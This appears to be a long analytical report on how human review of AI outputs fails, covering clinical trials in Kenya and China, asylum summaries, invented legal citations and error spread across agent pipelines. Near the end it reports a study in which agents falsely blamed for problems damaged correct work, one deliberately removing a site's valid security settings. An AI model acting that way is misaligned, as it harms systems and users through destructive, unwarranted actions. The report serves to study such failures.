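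The randomised study in *First, do NOHARM* found that physicians often trusted AI too little, whereas experiments with planted errors are designed to detect too much trust. Its 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case.

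If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers. Some of the steps they left out may have been counselling or follow-up that a generalist regards as outside the question.

Ignoring good advice also led to errors in dermatology. Physicians stopped 31 of CORA's wrong answers, but in 67 other decisions CORA was right and the physician ended up wrong. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had seen its answers. Medical Economics describes other research in which having a human check the AI's work lowered performance on tasks that AI did better than people.

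Physician review introduces errors as well as removing them, so an assessor who counts only the errors that reviewers catch will overestimate its benefit. This is still a weak argument for removing the physician, because an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a patient can tell a physician things that never reach the software.

### A live trial with no visible copying

The best evidence against widespread automation bias comes from a trial at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,069 patients, two thirds of whom talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If the 111 specialists had copied these reports, their notes on these patients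 might have differed from their notes on the others. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart (F1 score 0.57, P = 0.81), and separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatments found no significant differences.

The result deserves weight because it comes from real consultations, and it makes wholesale copying of the chatbot's style or habits unlikely. But the trial did not test what happens when a report is wrong, and a comparison of whole sets of notes can easily miss a few adopted errors. It also can't detect copying when a report gives the diagnosis the doctor would have reached anyway. On each of three measures, the reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in at most 5.7% of cases, although many notes were blank on the point being compared.

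The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, which is hardly long enough to check it but may also be too short for it to influence them much. However, 72 of the 111 evidently thought the reports had some influence, since they said the chatbot was useful for their decisions. Of those 72, 63 particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions.

### From short cases to real work

The experiments differ from ordinary work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Half of the cases in the two Pakistani trials contained planted errors, many times the rate anyone would accept in a working system. Sánchez concludes that studies like this show that people are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in practice. The experiments may underestimate how often users act on the wrong outputs they receive, because frequent errors may put participants on their guard,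 while a caseworker who hasn't noticed a bad summary for months has little reason to look for one.

Participants also know that a wrong answer will hurt nobody, which may make them careless. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Neither advice from ChatGPT-5.5 nor advice from another person changed how much they gave. Generosity is a matter of preference, so this result is weak evidence about decisions on diagnoses or benefit claims, but it suggests that people may be harder to influence when they have something to lose.

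Physicians also adopted many wrong answers in the dermatology and radiology studies, where the errors were the systems' own, so planting the errors is not the whole explanation. Time also matters. The physicians in the 44-person trial had 75 minutes for six cases, whereas the Chinese consultations lasted three or four minutes each. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias.

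Written cases also remove information that could expose an error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from fixed text, not from consultations in which the doctor is still asking questions. The clinicians in Nairobi could check the advice against the patient in front of them. The caseworker with a summary is in a position closer to that of the physician with a written case, except that she may have 70 pages to search. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. An assessor should therefore give most weight to experiments where checking is about as hard as in the real job.

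Another difference probably leads the experiments to underestimate how often people act on wrong outputs. The experiments often require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. In most offices, people see the summary first and may never form an independent view that could conflict with it.

### How much credit to give human review

An assessment should not count untested human review as protection against errors that the reviewer has no practical way of noticing. A caseworker who sees only a one-page summary of a file will not notice that it omits disability reports, however conscientious she is. Neither will a supervisor who countersigns without opening the file.

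An assessor can reasonably assume that a reviewer will catch some errors if the reviewer has the original documents, enough time to read them and the authority to disagree. The physicians in dermatology stopped 34% of wrong advice, and the clinicians in the CARE study, whose whole task was to review summaries, caught about half of the omissions. Before a local test, an assessor should therefore assume that reviewers catch at most about half of errors, and a third would be safer. These figures come from a few hundred decisions by medical professionals, so they are starting points at best.

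The benefits agency could run its own test on closed files where it knows the right decision, so no claimant is at risk. Some caseworkers would decide from the file alone, some with a correct summary and some with a faulty one. The group without a summary would serve as the baseline instead of a first answer, so the others could work in their usual order. The faulty summaries should contain errors the tool has made and be rare enough that caseworkers don't start looking for them.

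Suppose 40 caseworkers each see two faulty summaries among twenty files and reach the right decision in 48 of the 80 faulty cases. The rate of correct decisions is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 71%, or wider if a few caseworkers account for most of the failures. A cautious assessor would use 49%. The agency should report omissions separately from false statements, and repeat the test once caseworkers are used to the tool.

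Once the tool is live, the agency can also track how often caseworkers override it. As Sánchez says, an override rate near zero could mean that caseworkers accept everything or that the system is accurate. The rate is informative only when someone also audits a sample of the decisions.

The agency could strengthen the review by having caseworkers record a provisional decision from the file before they open the summary, but that would give up most of the time the tool was meant to save. The same conflict exists in the asylum service, where the summaries save caseworkers time on transcripts but the minister still relies on caseworkers to read all the evidence. Some caseworkers may just read faster. But evaluators who count the time saved as a benefit cannot also assume that people check as thoroughly as before, unless someone has measured it.

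## Following wrong advice in live use

Experiments with planted errors show what people might do with wrong advice. An assessor can find out what they did in real work by taking cases in which the system was wrong and comparing the user's notes from before and after the advice. Agweyu and colleagues did this for the GPT-4o adviser in the 16 Kenyan clinics, using records from July to September 2024.

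### Comparing notes before and after

The method suited these clinics because clinicians typed their notes on a patient before pressing the button to consult the system, so each case left three documents: the first notes, the system's response and the final notes. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,500 cases that matched the age mix of all eligible patients. They recruited 30 Kenyan physicians, trained them for half a day and had them score 30 practice cases against answers that four of the researchers had agreed on. They then excluded the practice cases and one routine follow-up visit, which left 1,469 cases.

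The reviewing physician recorded anything unsafe in the first notes, anything harmful in the response, and any change in the final notes. A change was attributed to the system only if it matched something specific in the response and differed from the first notes. When a response was potentially harmful, the clinics' quality team searched the patient's later records and any incident reports for signs of injury.

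| Finding | Cases | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| First notes raised a safety concern | 547 (37%) | |
| Clinician changed the notes because of the response | 552 (38%) | 194 major changes, 358 minor |
| Response reduced a risk in the first notes | 118 (8.0%) | 67 fully, 51 partly |
| Response contained a harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) | 37 major concerns, 78 minor |
| Final notes reflected the harmful recommendation | 67 (4.6%) | 25 fully, 42 partly |
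| Follow-up found an injury | 0 | |

The study's abstract misstates the benefit. It says that risk was "fully mitigated" in 118 encounters, which it gives as 8.0% of the total and 12.1% of the cases with amended notes. But the 118 includes partial reductions. Risk was fully reduced in 67 encounters, which is 12.1% of the 552 cases with amended notes.

The advice still reduced risk in more cases than it added any, although these counts take no account of severity.

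The finding of no injuries also does not rule out a meaningful risk. If adopted advice injured one patient in 25, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no injuries in 67 cases. The quality team could find only what the clinics had on record, so it might have missed a patient who got worse and went to another hospital. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a later study at 15 of the clinics, had results from routine follow-up calls for fewer than 40% of visits.

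### Did clinicians prefer the harmful advice?

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The result is alarming, and other researchers have started to cite the 58% figure. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, give it as 59%, describe the study as prospective, though it was retrospective, and conclude that clinicians did not reliably catch the system's failures. They mention that nobody found an injury, but not that Agweyu and colleagues had doubts about which recommendations were harmful.

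The 58% is 67 of 115 harmful recommendations. The paper describes the 22% as a share of the cases with beneficial advice, but it matches 118 of the 547 cases with a safety concern in the first notes, whether or not the response helped. The paper also counts 362 cases in which clinicians kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance. Adding the 118 gives 480 cases with beneficial advice and a rate of 25%, so the wrong denominator makes little difference. Excluding partial adoption changes the rates more. Clinicians fully adopted 22% of the harmful recommendations (25 of 115), and beneficial advice fully removed the risk in 14% of cases (67 of 480).

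A bigger problem is that the two percentages measure different behaviour. Clinicians got no credit for following good advice unless they changed the notes, but they could be counted as following bad advice when they did nothing. In 37 of the harmful responses, for example, the system left out a critical possible diagnosis. If the final notes also left it out, they matched the harmful output, even if the clinician had barely looked at the response. Similarly, if a response approved a wrong drug already in the notes, a clinician who left the drug there could be counted as following the advice.

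Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases. If every harmful response had merely approved a mistake in the first notes, and clinicians had revised those notes at the usual rate, about 62% of harmful responses would count as followed without having influenced anyone. The actual figure was 58%. Some responses did recommend something new and harmful, and in one published example the clinician followed the advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. But ordinary reluctance to revise notes could explain much of the gap between 58% and 22% without any preference for bad advice.

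An audit after the study supports this reading. The researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had flagged as major concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. The audit did not cover the 78 minor concerns.

The audit is hard to square with the published counts, which sort the 1,469 cases into five groups:

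- 803 had no risk at any point.
- In 118, the response reduced a risk.
- In 420, the clinician kept to a risky plan.
- In 115, the response was harmful.
- In 13, the clinician introduced a new risk unprompted.

The groups add up to 1,469, so they apparently don't overlap. The groups of 118 and 420 account for 538 of the 547 cases with a safety concern in the first notes, which leaves at most nine harmful responses to notes that a reviewer had considered unsafe. If the system often endorsed existing errors, reviewers may have missed those errors in the notes, noticed them only when the response repeated them, and then blamed the system for the clinician's mistake.

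An assessor who repeats this kind of review should record separately whether the system introduced an error, endorsed one the clinician had already made, or failed to mention something. If a new error in the response also appears in the notes, that is good evidence that the clinician adopted it. Endorsement may also do harm by reassuring a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered, but detecting this requires a comparison with clinicians who got no response.

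The 2024 study had no such control group. Clinicians may have pressed the button before they had finished writing, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may already have had some of the later additions in mind. Some of the 118 improvements and 67 adoptions could therefore have happened anyway. Clinicians may also have consulted the system more often about difficult patients, and then the rates would not apply to ordinary visits.

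### The reviewers' influence on the figures

One reviewer flagged 10 of the 37 major concerns. Each reviewer scored at most 120 cases, and at the average rate would have flagged about three. Excluding that reviewer's cases would lower the rate of major concerns from 2.5% to about 2%, so one strict physician does not account for the finding. However, only a tenth of the cases had a second physician's score, so the rest depend on one physician's opinion.

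Korom and colleagues describe an earlier audit of the same version of the adviser, in which the clinics' quality team scored 100 randomly chosen cases. One had too few notes to judge, and the team found nothing harmful in the other 99. If the true rate of harmful responses were 7.8%, a sample of 99 would contain none about three times in 10,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At 2.5%, the rate of major concerns, this would happen about 8% of the time. The quality team may have passed over problems that the outside physicians later called minor. The same team also searched for injured patients in the 2024 study, which is another reason for an independent follow-up.

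### Hidden alerts as a baseline

Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, rebuilt the adviser in January 2025. Clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The new version checked their notes as they typed and showed a green tick, a yellow bell that they could ignore, or a red pop-up that they had to acknowledge. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see the alerts. For the other half, the software generated and stored the same alerts without showing them.

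The hidden alerts provide the baseline that was missing in 2024. In the control group, 45% to 50% of visits started with a red alert and about 40% ended with one, so clinicians corrected some problems without any prompting. A before-and-after review would have attributed those corrections to the system.

At first the visible alerts hardly helped, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster and coached clinicians to act on the alerts, and the share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in the group with alerts.

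This is much better evidence of benefit than the 2024 study, though Penda and OpenAI produced it and OpenAI paid for it. The physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would not favour either group, but it makes the absolute error rates unreliable.

The coaching may also have encouraged clinicians to follow wrong alerts. Penda told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That rate goes up whenever a clinician overrides an alert, even if the alert is wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to vomiting patients who could not keep tablets down. In 32% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, the reviewing physicians saw no treatment error, so some of the overrides were probably right. Deployers who want to reward good use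 of advice should check a sample of overrides before counting them against anyone.

Physicians also found a treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment. A study that tracks only the system's recommendations will miss these errors.

The same gap affects the study's conclusion that the adviser "did not actively cause harm". Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten weeks, seven of them about patients whose clinicians could see the alerts. In three of the seven, the system failed to suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, one child was wrongly diagnosed with a stomach ulcer, and one clinician missed a positive test for a stomach infection. The system did not cause these errors, but it was meant to catch them. In three of the five control-group reports, hidden red alerts might have prevented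 the problem if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of those three patients, a young adult with chest pain, died.

### The randomised trial

The 2025 trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed patients far more thoroughly and found no significant difference in treatment failure. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the adviser phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them. Two physicians then independently judged each possible failure.

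An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 768 of the 1,000 at least in part and rejected the other 232. Multiplying the share rated unsafe by the share followed would not reliably estimate how much unsafe advice clinicians followed, because they may treat bad alerts differently from good ones. The panel considered the clinician's choice to follow or reject the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 232 rejections, clinicians followed the advice fully or partly in at least 484 of them. Since most of the advice was sound, the usual fault was probably following only some of it.

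During the trial, 14 patients in the group with the adviser died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. Reviewers linked none of these events to the system. The paper's abstract concludes that the assistance "was safe", and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* repeats this. But the paper's discussion cautions that the lack of a difference does not show that care with the adviser is as safe as care without it. This caution is justified because detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

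Two weeks may also be too short to see some effects. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the adviser with helping her catch a baby's heart defect: "That child would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had missed it, the child might have seemed fine for the next 14 days. The same is true of many diagnoses that wrong advice could lead a clinician to miss.

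Assessors also cannot rely on patients to report mistakes. In the study by Korom and colleagues, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had wanted medicine and received it. An assessor who treated return visits or complaints as signs of error would have rated the inappropriate prescribing as better.

### Asylum summaries

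The Home Office pilot of its asylum summariser measured time, decision quality and caseworkers' opinions of the tool, but it did not track whether errors in the summaries affected decisions. Specialists had already withdrawn the summaries they found to be faulty, so only errors they missed could have affected a decision.

Quality reviewers did not attribute any of the faulty decisions they found to the tool, but the evaluation doesn't report how many decisions they sampled. Caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95, which is too few to reveal an occasional wrong refusal. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence because people in the experiments were bad at judging how advice affected them. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so anyone who doubted a summary had to search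 the transcript for the relevant passage.

The failure rate has since been higher in live use. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office checked 203 summaries from the full rollout and 45 failed. That is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 28%. The ministry has not published its marking form or the sampling results, so it is unclear whether the checkers applied the same standard as in the pilot or how serious the failures were.

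Nobody now screens most summaries before caseworkers read them. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the ministry plans no independent audit. The group campaigns against the tool, but its findings come from ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses. In April the responsible minister, Norris, pointed to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, which assess whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. A caseworker could pass these checks despite relying on a false sentence in the summary.

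The 45 failed summaries would be a good place to start tracing. The Kenyan method needs some changes, because a caseworker who reads the summary first leaves no earlier notes to compare. If a summary contains a false statement, the ministry could search the decision letter for the same claim. If the claim is in the letter but nowhere in the evidence, the caseworker almost certainly took it from the summary.

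An omission leaves no such wording behind. To check whether one affected a decision, the ministry would have to give the full file, without the summary, to a second caseworker who doesn't know the first decision. Caseworkers sometimes disagree even on identical evidence, so the ministry should do the same for claims with sound summaries and see whether the two decisions differ more often when the summary was faulty.

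Illingworth notes that applicants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. Showing the 45 people concerned their summaries would also let them point out errors the checkers missed, and would give anyone already refused a reason to ask for a new decision.

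## Errors that spread through records, software and agents

Suppose the benefits agency finds the disability report and restores the claimant's allowance, but leaves the faulty summary in her file. A year later, a new caseworker reads that the claimant missed two appointments without good reason. The housing team has copied that sentence into its records. A fraud-detection program finds it in both places and counts two sources, although both copies come from the same summary.

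### Records that later readers trust

Transcription tools are one way such errors get into files. They record a conversation between, say, a social worker and a client, and draft the official notes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the British charity CARE, reports that 85 local authorities use them in social care and that 98% of family doctors have access to one through a single platform. It also reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records.

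The briefing draws on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The interviewees accepted full responsibility for the notes, but their views of the tools' reliability varied significantly, a finding quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Interviews like these can establish that errors happen, but not how often.

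The false warnings have been observed, but harm from them is only plausible so far. For example, a social worker might read one of them two years later and count it against a mother when deciding whether her child is safe at home.

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a similar risk in medicine, using a hypothetical case. A model writes a discharge summary that lists a stopped drug as continued, and a rushed hospital doctor signs it. The family doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient has to go back to hospital. The case is plausible because the family doctor would naturally assume from the signature that somebody had checked the list.

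### Invented precedents in court orders

The evidence from courts is better because their orders are usually public and the losing side has a reason to check them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a divorce in which the husband had given his wife notice by publication instead of having the papers delivered to her. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, saying he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and apparently also drafted the order.

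The wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal. The lawyer responded with a brief containing 15 citations, 11 of them either invented or irrelevant. The appeal court threw out the order, required a new hearing and imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

The observed harm is that the wife had to appeal to get a proper hearing. The opinion does not establish whether the invented cases also caused her to lose the first decision, since the trial judge might have ruled against her anyway.

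In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings containing errors that experts thought looked like AI hallucinations (The Washington Times, 2025). The Mississippi ruling had blocked a state law on diversity programmes and referred to parties and legal provisions that did not exist. The judge replaced it with a new restraining order, which suggests he would have blocked the law even without the errors. The New Jersey ruling contained invented quotations. India's Supreme Court has taken up a trial court's use of invented precedents (SCC Online, *AI-made fake precedents surface in trial court order; Supreme Court issues notice*).

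Opposing lawyers are an important safeguard. Fox News reports that lawyers alerted both federal judges to the errors. But this safeguard fails if both sides make the same mistake. Legal Cheek's *US judge stops case after lawyers on both sides cite AI-hallucinated cases* (2026) describes another case in Mississippi, where the judge cancelled the trial and sanctioned lawyers on both sides. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that a retired judge overseeing part of a case in California at first believed a brief's invented citations and almost put them into an order.

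Even errors that a court catches can harm people uninvolved in the case. Oregon's Supreme Court said that the time it spends on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases" (OPB, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026).

Nobody knows how many invented precedents are still treated as valid. Charlotin's public database of decisions that deal with AI-invented material mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so it can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

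Invented sources also get into government documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments, and the West Midlands police report is a similar case. Later writers may cite the official document without looking for its source, and their readers are then even less likely to discover that the source does not exist.

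### The arithmetic of a pipeline

Software can pass on an error without anyone reading it, and each step can add new ones. Suppose the benefits agency automates ten steps, from scanning the post to drafting the decision letter, and each step is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody repairs any, the share of claims that get through without an error is:

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

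About 96 claims in every 1,000 then have at least one error. Checks can reduce this number, but only if they work well and fail independently.

| Arrangement | Claims left with an error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No checks | 96 |
| Check after every step that repairs half the errors | 49 |
| Same checks, but each also spoils 1 in 200 correct results | 95 |
| One final check that repairs every error in half of the faulty claims | 48 |
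| Two such final checks, failing independently | 24 |
| Two such final checks, missing the same claims | 48 |

The third row shows that a little overcorrection can make a check useless. After each step, the error rate is 0.01 × 0.5 for the errors the check misses plus 0.99 × 0.005 for those it creates, which is almost exactly the original 1%.

When errors share a cause, the estimate for the ten steps overstates the number of faulty claims. If the same badly scanned files cause errors at every step, the errors are concentrated in fewer claims, and in the extreme case only 10 claims in 1,000 are faulty. Shared causes also make the checks less effective than estimated. If two reviewers both work from the bad scan, the second catches no additional errors.

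### Many edits to one document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up over a long job. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes. Each model made a change, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then had to reverse it. A model that made no errors would return the original document after ten rounds, but the three best models had corrupted or lost 25% of the content on average.

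The losses built up unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, preserved 96.8% after one round. Ten rounds at that rate would leave 72%, but it preserved 80.9%. In 62% of its runs, no single round lost as much as ten points. In the others, rounds with such large losses accounted for most of the damage. Many documents came back nearly intact and some came back badly damaged, so few had losses close to the 19% average. A manager who opens three or four of them could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

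Short tests can also mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. An assessor should therefore test a system over as many steps as it will take in real work.

The exercise is harsher than most office work, where people seldom reverse every edit and someone may check the document between edits. Newer models probably lose less content. OpenAI's GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

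### Agents that read one another's work

Some systems divide a job among several agents that pass results to one another. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in such systems while the agents answered questions that required several documents. An error in one agent's input reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

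Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false claim much like an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent picks up the claim from another agent in one round, and δ the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. If every agent reads the work of k others, a claim that few agents hold will start to spread when:

$$\beta k > \delta$$

Across four ways of connecting the agents, the best estimates of β were between 0.37 and 0.92, while δ was at most 0.025. The agents readily adopted the planted claim and almost never dropped it. By the end, the claim had reached between 82% and 100% of the agents.

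*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from 250 chains of three models, in which later models could revise earlier answers. A score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

However, the revisions may not have caused the improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. LLaMA may write fewer unsupported claims in any position, and the main comparison can't rule this out because LLaMA never went first.

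Automated scoring can also count catching an error as spreading it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which agents planned trips together and one of them had weather data for the wrong month. When another agent reported the mistake, the automated judge counted the report as a new hallucination. An assessor should therefore read a sample of the messages before trusting any figure for how far an error spread.

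Having a coordinating agent check other agents' results seems to limit the spread of errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent did. But on a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. For work like that, using fewer agents may be better than adding a checker.

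All of these are experiments, so the harm to real people from errors passed between agents remains plausible rather than observed.

### The same error in many organisations

Suppose a woman with an unusual medical record applies to three agencies, each with a 10% chance of misreading it. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread it in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all use the same model, and it reads a given record the same way each time, all three will misread it in one case in ten. The average number of wrong decisions is the same, but more of them affect the same people, who then have no other agency to try.

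LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* describes a study of AI-written case notes in which terms such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men. Similar needs in women were more likely to be omitted or described in less serious terms. If many councils used a model with this bias, women could get less care in all of them. This harm is plausible but has not been observed, and LSE notes that it's unclear which models councils use.

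Buying models from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on six scenarios about companies' use of AI, each describing a correlation without enough evidence to show causation. The models declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials when the question was framed academically, but in only 7% to 18% when it was framed as a request for practical advice, with no significant difference between the models.

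Asking the models in a follow-up to reconsider the causal relationship restored their caution in 71% to 100% of cases. This takes little effort, but the user has to suspect a problem first. All the scenarios were on one subject, so other errors may be less widely shared.

### Tracing and recalling an error

To correct an error everywhere, an organisation needs to know where it started and who received it. In the benefits case, four kinds of record would provide most of this information.

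| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Provenance label | "Model-written on 3 March, not checked against the file" |
| Link from claim to source | "Missed two appointments: see page 12" |
| Step log | Scanner could not read page 52, so the summariser never received it |
| List of recipients | Housing team copied the summary on 9 March; fraud program read it on 10 March |

The label should stay attached when someone copies the text. The fraud program could then detect that its two sources are the same, and next year's summariser could use only the original documents, not old summaries, so that the old mistake doesn't become part of the evidence for the new summary.

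Links from claims to their sources can help people or software stop a false statement early. Xie and colleagues built a graph that tracks claims as they pass between agents and intervenes when one looks wrong. In tests with a planted error, it prevented the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. Links are much less useful for catching omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence to trace.

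Step logs help to find the faulty step, which may not be where the error first becomes visible. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tested two ways of identifying it. Looking for unusual changes at each agent succeeded 43% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 23%. A method that also accounted for errors inherited from earlier agents succeeded 77% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

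The benefit of a long log may be smaller in other systems. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used logs to predict which agents had made errors. In sequential systems, tracking risk across several steps raised the prediction score by 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Once the agency has found the error, it should notify everyone on the list directly. If it relies on recipients to forward the correction, and each does so 80% of the time, a correction that must be forwarded three times will arrive only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). The notice should quote the wrong sentence, give the correct information with its source, and name the decisions that need to be reviewed. The Georgia court, for example, struck out the invented cases and also ordered a new hearing.

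The agency should keep the wrong version and clearly mark it as wrong, instead of deleting it. The judge in Mississippi expunged his original order, which makes it harder for someone with a copy to find out what was wrong with it.

Corrections need checking too. OPB reports that in the Oregon case, the court asked the plaintiffs to resubmit their papers, and less than 12 hours later they filed a declaration citing at least four more nonexistent cases.

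Agents may also act on a mistaken correction. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks in which the work was already correct, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The worst model damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. In one task, an agent removed a website's valid security certificate settings even though it had recognised that this would take the secure site down.

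An automatic gate on the agents' actions reduced the damage by 74%. The benefits agency could use a simple version that requires a caseworker to open page 52 and confirm the correction before any software changes the claimant's records.

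## Estimating the expected harm

To forecast how many people a system will harm, an assessor multiplies the measurements from each step between a wrong output and an injured person. The calculation is done separately for each grade of severity, *g*:

$$H_g = N \times r_g \times a_g \times m_g \times h_g$$

- $N$ is the number of cases the system handles in the period.
- $r_g$ is the share of cases with an output wrong enough to cause harm of that grade.
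- $a_g$ is the share of those outputs that users adopt.
- $m_g$ is the share of adopted errors that later checks miss.
- $h_g$ is the chance that someone then suffers harm of that grade.

Suppose the benefits agency expects 20,000 summaries a year, and 2% will omit a report that should have kept a payment going. Caseworkers decide to stop the payment in 40% of those cases, and the phone call before the stop takes effect catches half of these errors. The agency will wrongly stop 80 payments a year (20,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5). If one in twenty of these stops ends in eviction, the agency can expect four severe harms and 76 moderate ones.

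Adding the grades requires a common unit. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used healthy time lost. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician who had examined the same patient then estimated how much healthy life the patient would have lost under each plan compared with the physician's own plan. The average loss under the unassisted plans was 1,018 hours, or about six weeks. The model's feedback lowered this by 147 hours, but the standard error was 353 hours, so the true effect could be a sizeable benefit or harm. The benefits agency has no accepted way to convert an eviction into hours, so it would do better to report the two grades separately.

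### Why the terms must come from the same cases

Each share in the formula applies only to the cases left by the previous step. For example, the adoption term is the share of *harmful* outputs that users adopt, which may be very different from the share of all outputs that they adopt.

Suppose 9,000 claimants have short files and 1,000 have long ones. The tool omits vital evidence from 1% of the short files and 10% of the long ones. Caseworkers can check a short file quickly, so they act on only 20% of those omissions, but they act on 90% of the omissions from long files. The result is 18 wrong decisions on short files and 90 on long ones, a total of 108. An assessor who averages each rate over all 10,000 files gets an omission rate of 1.9% and an adoption rate of 27%, then multiplies them and forecasts only 51 wrong decisions. Combining rates from different studies, such as an error rate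 from Kenyan clinics and an adoption rate from dermatologists, can produce the same kind of error.

Even a correct total can hide a group at higher risk. Agweyu and colleagues broke down their 2024 results by age:

| Age | Encounters | Harmful responses | Harmful advice adopted | Existing risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 350 | 24 | 16 | 27 |
| 5–17 | 225 | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 18–39 | 730 | 56 | 25 | 59 |
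| 40–59 | 150 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
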